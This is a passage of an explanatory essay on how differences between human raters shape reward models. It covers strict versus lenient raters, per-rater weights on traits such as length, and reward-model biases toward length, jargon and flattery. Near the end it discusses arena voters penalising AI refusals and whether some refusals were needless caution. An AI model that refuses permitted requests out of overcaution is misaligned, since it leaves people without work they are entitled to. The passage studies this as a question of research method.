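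Inconsistency is unlikely to explain all disagreement between raters. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists agreed with their own earlier judgments more than with each other's. Random slips also harm the instrument less than lasting differences in how raters rank items. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) considers parole judges whose decisions vary with the time of day and shows that a weaker condition, stochastic monotonicity, can replace ordinary monotonicity. Under this condition, raters can contradict themselves on single items, as long as the lenient ones are still more likely to approve.

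### What each failure does to a correction

When raters have different priorities, a single offset per rater is wrong for most items. Suppose a rater takes off an extra point for any factual slip but otherwise grades like everyone else. If half the answers contain a slip, the rater's estimated offset is −0.5. After correction, the rater's scores are half a point below the other raters' for answers with a slip and half a point above for the rest. A separate offset for each kind of answer would fix this but requires more ratings, and the developer may prefer to keep the difference as a legitimate opinion.

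The instrument has the same problem if a rater is strict in one queue and lenient in another. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest estimating each rater's leniency separately in each queue if this threatens average monotonicity. They add that the simpler version is usually more precise and need not be badly biased.

When raters differ in skill, an offset may correct nothing. The two software reviewers have the same approval rate, so a leniency correction leaves their approvals unchanged. Yet 97% of the changes the skilled reviewer approves are sound, compared with only 87% of the other's. The developer has to give the less skilled reviewer's verdicts less weight or train that reviewer. To measure skill, the developer can slip changes with known faults into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches and how many sound changes each one blocks. The same data show whether lenient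 reviewers tend to be less skilled, which would bias the instrument.

Comparing only the strictest rater with the most lenient one also produces fewer reversals. In Sigstad's data, this pair's votes were reversed in 4.3% of cases in São Paulo, 2.6% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 1.1% in the US Supreme Court. But the comparison discards everyone else's ratings, and it can still mislead if the most lenient rater is also the least skilled.

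## What rater assignment can reveal about reward-model bias

Suppose a reward model scores long answers higher than short ones of the same quality. It may have learned this from a few raters who strongly prefer long answers, or from a mild preference that nearly all raters share. Hiring different people would fix the problem in the first case but not the second. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to find out how much the reward model would change if other people from the same pool had labeled the same answers.

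The leniency instrument uses random assignment to find out what a rater's decision caused, but it does so by comparing individual items, which doesn't work for reward models.

### Labels affect answers that other people rated

In the software example, approving one change had no effect on whether another change was faulty. A reward model is different because the developer trains it on all the labels and it then scores every answer, so one rater's labels also affect the scores of answers that other people rated.

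Suppose raters P and Q each compare half of a randomly divided set of answer pairs, each with a long and a short answer of equal quality. P picks the long answer 70% of the time and Q picks it 50% of the time. A reward model trained only on P's labels would score long answers 0.85 points higher than short ones, while one trained only on Q's would score them equally. A model trained on both sets of labels scores long answers 0.41 points higher, because they win 60% of all the comparisons. This gap is the same on P's pairs as on Q's, so comparing the model's scores on the two sets would not show that the raters had affected it differently.

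Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found such spillovers in real data. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different random subsets of the people in PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment, another collection of human preferences. Each comparison was in 20 of the training sets and missing from the other five. The models predicted most choices well even without training on the person who had made them, so they must have learned from other people's labels. Their preference for longer and more complex answers also carried over to new comparisons. When someone had preferred the simpler answer, the models tended to predict that correctly only after training on that person's choices.

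The developer therefore has to compare reward models trained on different people's labels. Each training run then counts as one observation, however many labels it uses.

### When people write their own prompts

Two reward models can also differ because their raters saw different prompts. On many platforms, people write a prompt and then judge the answers to it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that people's goals then influence both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. The data can't show how laypeople would judge those answers, because no layperson saw them.

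Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters with HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of human preferences. In one part, raters chose the more helpful answer. In the other, people wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the labels favor the less harmful answer. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that every pair of answers had a label for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's goal, from 50% (no connection) to 100% (as in the original data).

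When the type of prompt always matched the rater's goal in training, the reward models did well on new cases that also matched. On mismatched cases, such as a harmful prompt judged for helpfulness, they were right just under 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on these cases improved as training included more mismatches. Changes to the model's design also helped, except when every training example matched. The problem is probably harder in practice, because these models had access to the goal behind each label, and developers usually don't know their raters' goals.

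Strict and lenient raters may also write different prompts. If they do, reward models trained on each group's labels will differ even if both groups would have judged any answer the same way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative group of people the gold standard. PRISM doesn't meet this standard because its participants wrote their own prompts.

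### Training on strict and lenient raters separately

If a platform does assign the work at random, a developer can test whether strict and lenient raters produce different reward models:

1. Measure each rater's strictness on items that won't be used for training, such as a calibration set. Otherwise, raters who happened to get poor answers would count as strict, and the strict raters' training data would contain worse answers.
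2. Divide the raters in each queue into a strict half and a lenient half, and use equally many labels from each. Ideally, both halves have labeled the same pairs.
3. Train one reward model on each half's labels, with the same base model and settings.
4. Score the same held-out answers with both models and measure how they differ, for example in how often they prefer the longer of two answers.
5. Divide the raters into random halves many times, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each split.

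Models trained on labels from any two groups of raters will differ somewhat, and the random splits show how large such differences usually are. Suppose the lenient raters' model scores the longer answer higher in 70% of held-out pairs and the strict raters' model does so in 58%. If only one of 99 random splits produces a gap of 12 points or more, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. The random splits have to keep all of a rater's labels together. Otherwise each rater's tastes would influence both models, and the random gaps would be too small.

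A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random splits. Adding the real split makes 20, which means training 40 reward models, two per split. This is practical with small models. Verhoeven and colleagues used a base model with about a billion parameters and reached the same conclusions with a larger one.

The comparison should use the models' choices between answers rather than their raw scores, because the level of the scores is arbitrary and their spread depends on how consistent the raters were. The models must also share the same base model, because reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025).

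If the raters made comparisons and differed only in their offsets, the offsets would cancel and the two reward models would be alike. A clear gap between the models therefore means that strict raters also have different tastes or skills. The gap doesn't show that asking the same people to be stricter would have the same effect, because strict raters may be older, more careful or more expert than lenient ones.

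No published study appears to have split raters by strictness in this way. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, but they split raters by demographic group. They selected prompts about gender and asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to them. They then fine-tuned separate language models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. They did this with seven base models.

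Models trained on women's feedback wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback wrote more emotionally aware answers than those trained on conservative raters', and the same was true of White raters compared with Black raters. The differences, as scored by an AI judge, were between 3 and 5 percentage points. In all three comparisons, the models that scored better were trained on the group that had rated the original answers more harshly, as we would expect if strictness matters.

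Ali and colleagues' seven base models all learned from the same people, so pooling them doesn't show how much the results would change with other raters from the same groups. Random splits would show this. They also trained the language models directly on the preferences, so they had no separate reward model to examine. Demographic groups are also a poor substitute for strictness. Of the six traits Raj tested in PRISM, only gender was significantly linked to raters' offsets, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

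*PAFO* (2026) trains separate reward models for different groups of users, but it starts each minority group's model from one trained on everybody's data. This makes sense for personalization, where a small group may have too few labels of its own. But in a test of rater differences, the shared starting point would make the models look more alike than the raters are.

### Estimating each rater's taste for a trait

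Splitting raters by strictness will miss tastes that have nothing to do with strictness. If half of the strict raters love long answers and half hate them, and the same is true of the lenient raters, the two reward models will treat length in the same way. A more direct approach is to estimate how much each rater cares about length. Liu and colleagues show that a simple reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two answers. The analyst can give each rater a separate weight in that regression:

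log-odds that rater j prefers A to B = (w + d<sub>j</sub>) × (length of A − length of B) + terms for other traits

Here w is the average weight on length and d<sub>j</sub> is how far rater j's weight is from it. As with approval rates, chance makes the estimated weights vary more than the true ones, so the analyst would need to find that the estimated weights vary more than chance can explain. The analyst needs a code identifying each rater, many judgments per rater and a measure of each trait, but doesn't have to train any reward models.

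Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from PRISM. They compared only answers to the same prompt, which removes each rater's offset. They also divided each person's ratings by the spread of those ratings, so that a rater with a high slope wouldn't appear to care more about everything.

On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. This effect of length varied between raters with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of raters prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The test statistic for these differences was 103, while in simulated data where raters had identical tastes it never rose above 8. Raters also clearly differed in how they weighted four of the other 11 traits.

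The participants' choice of prompts could have caused some of this, because length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, but adjusting for such factors barely changed the result. The result also has some independent support, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

But a cruder method that relies on fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that people's tastes for length differ. Even if they do, PRISM can't show which people like long answers. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, from separate halves of their conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is normal with about six conversations per person, even when tastes differ.

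*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding the relevant traits automatically. The method looks for recurring differences between paired answers, has a language model describe each one, and estimates how each affects people's choices. In the Community Alignment data, giving each rater separate weights improved predictions of unseen choices, which also suggests that raters' tastes differ.

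*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming linear preferences can seriously distort estimates of this kind. Suppose two raters both think 200 words is the ideal length. One gets answers of 50 to 150 words and seems to prefer longer answers, while the other gets answers of 250 to 400 words and seems to prefer shorter ones. Random assignment prevents this false difference by giving both raters a similar mix of answers.

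Rater assignment doesn't help with traits that usually occur together, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed in another experiment. They trained reward models on answers in which truthfulness and following instructions were correlated to varying degrees, and tested them on answers where the more truthful one tended to follow instructions less well. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two traits were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. On new answers that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem.

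Confident tone is hard to separate from other traits because confident answers may also be longer or more accurate. To isolate it, a developer can have a language model write confident and hedged versions of the same answer, then assign these pairs to raters at random.

### Removing one rater at a time

A rater with extreme tastes has little effect on the reward model if they supplied only a small share of the labels. To measure one rater's influence, the developer can train the model with and without that person's labels and compare how the two versions score the same held-out answers. The developer can then repeat the comparison several times, removing the same number of labels at random instead, with a new random seed for each training run. The rater has an unusual influence if removing their labels changes the scores more than nearly all of the random removals do.

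Suppose one of ten raters picks the longer of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and the other nine pick it 50% of the time. If they all do an equal share of the rating, the reward model scores long answers 0.16 points higher. If the unusual rater does 30% of the rating, the difference is 0.49 points. In both cases, the difference disappears when the developer removes that rater. The test is therefore most useful for small pools and for projects where a few people do much of the rating. In PRISM, leaving out one of about 1,400 people would probably change the model less than a new random seed would.

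No published study appears to have removed human raters one by one from a reward model's training data. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 models, each without about a fifth of the people, which is too few models to separate the effects of more than a thousand individuals. They did find a group effect in Community Alignment. Models trained without people who had at most a secondary education were much worse at predicting those people's choices. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the models had learned something specific to that round. This could include the prompts people wrote as well as their judgments.

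Retraining a large model for every rater takes a lot of compute. Influence functions avoid this by estimating how a trained model's errors on chosen test examples would change if one training label counted for slightly less. Adding up these estimates over all of a rater's labels would approximate the effect of removing that rater. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used influence functions to find biased labels in a reward model's training data. They worked better than all the alternatives tested, both for labels that favored long answers and for labels that favored flattery. However, the researchers had created the biased labels by reversing existing ones, and real raters' biases may be less obvious. The method also needs test examples free of the bias, so the developer has to know beforehand what an unbiased choice looks like.

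### Tracing biases to the training data

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of reward-model biases in the labels. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite answers to add more of it while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per trait.

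The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, having more of a trait correlated at +0.36 with being chosen by a reward model and at −0.12 with being chosen by people.

All four models were trained on the same preference data, and a sample of 2,500 comparisons from it showed related patterns. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

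Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. How often the models disagree with people is weak evidence for this. Suppose people prefer the version with jargon 54.4% of the time, and a reward model learns this exactly. It scores that version only 0.18 points higher, but because the model always picks the higher score, it chooses the jargon whenever two responses differ only in jargon. This perfectly trained model would still disagree with the majority of three people on about 43% of those pairs. The correlations are better evidence, because the models favored traits that people slightly disliked.

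Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on comparisons in which an ordinary answer beat one with an added trait. This reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favored these two traits more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

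The study doesn't report which rater made each choice in the training data. The 65.5% for structured answers could mean that every rater mildly prefers them, or that 31% of raters always choose them and the rest have no preference. With rater codes, the developer could estimate a separate weight for each rater and find out which is true.

### Biases that all raters share

Random assignment can only expose differences between raters, so it can't reveal a bias they all share. Suppose all ten raters in the earlier example pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher. But data from strict and lenient raters produces the same model, every rater gives length the same weight, and removing any one rater changes nothing.

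We can split a rater's weight on a trait into three parts:

rater's weight = weight the trait deserves + bias shared by all raters + rater's own deviation

With random assignment, an analyst can estimate each rater's deviation and the sum of the weight length deserves and the raters' shared bias, but can't separate the last two. If length deserved 0.1 more weight and the shared bias were 0.1 smaller, every choice would be as likely as before. Adding raters from the same pool won't help, so the developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on the raters' preferences.

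For factual questions, that standard can be verified correctness. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. A developer could measure this bias with questions that have known answers, such as math problems. Each pair would contain a correct and a wrong answer, and a coin flip would decide which of them sounds confident. Suppose the results are:

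| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Raters choose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Hedged | 80% |
| Hedged | Confident | 60% |

In log-odds, these rates are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the weight raters give to correctness. Half the difference between them, 0.49, is the weight they give to a confident tone. Because of the coin flip, tone is unrelated to which answer is correct, so all of the 0.49 is bias by this standard, even if every rater has it to the same degree. The developer can then score the same pairs with the reward model to see whether it has learned the bias.

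Knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell us how long or warm it should be, or when an AI system should refuse a request. Movva and colleagues found that voters on LMArena (now called Arena) had a stronger preference against refusals than for or against anything else measured. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after accounting for length. When the researchers relabeled the harmful examples in these data, the resulting model's safety score on *RewardBench 2* rose by 37%, with no loss in general performance.

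The standard here was a safety benchmark, which reflects its designers' view of what an AI system should refuse. Some voters may have objected to needless caution rather than wanted harmful answers. A developer who relabels their votes is choosing the benchmark's standard over the voters' own, and has to justify that choice on other grounds.
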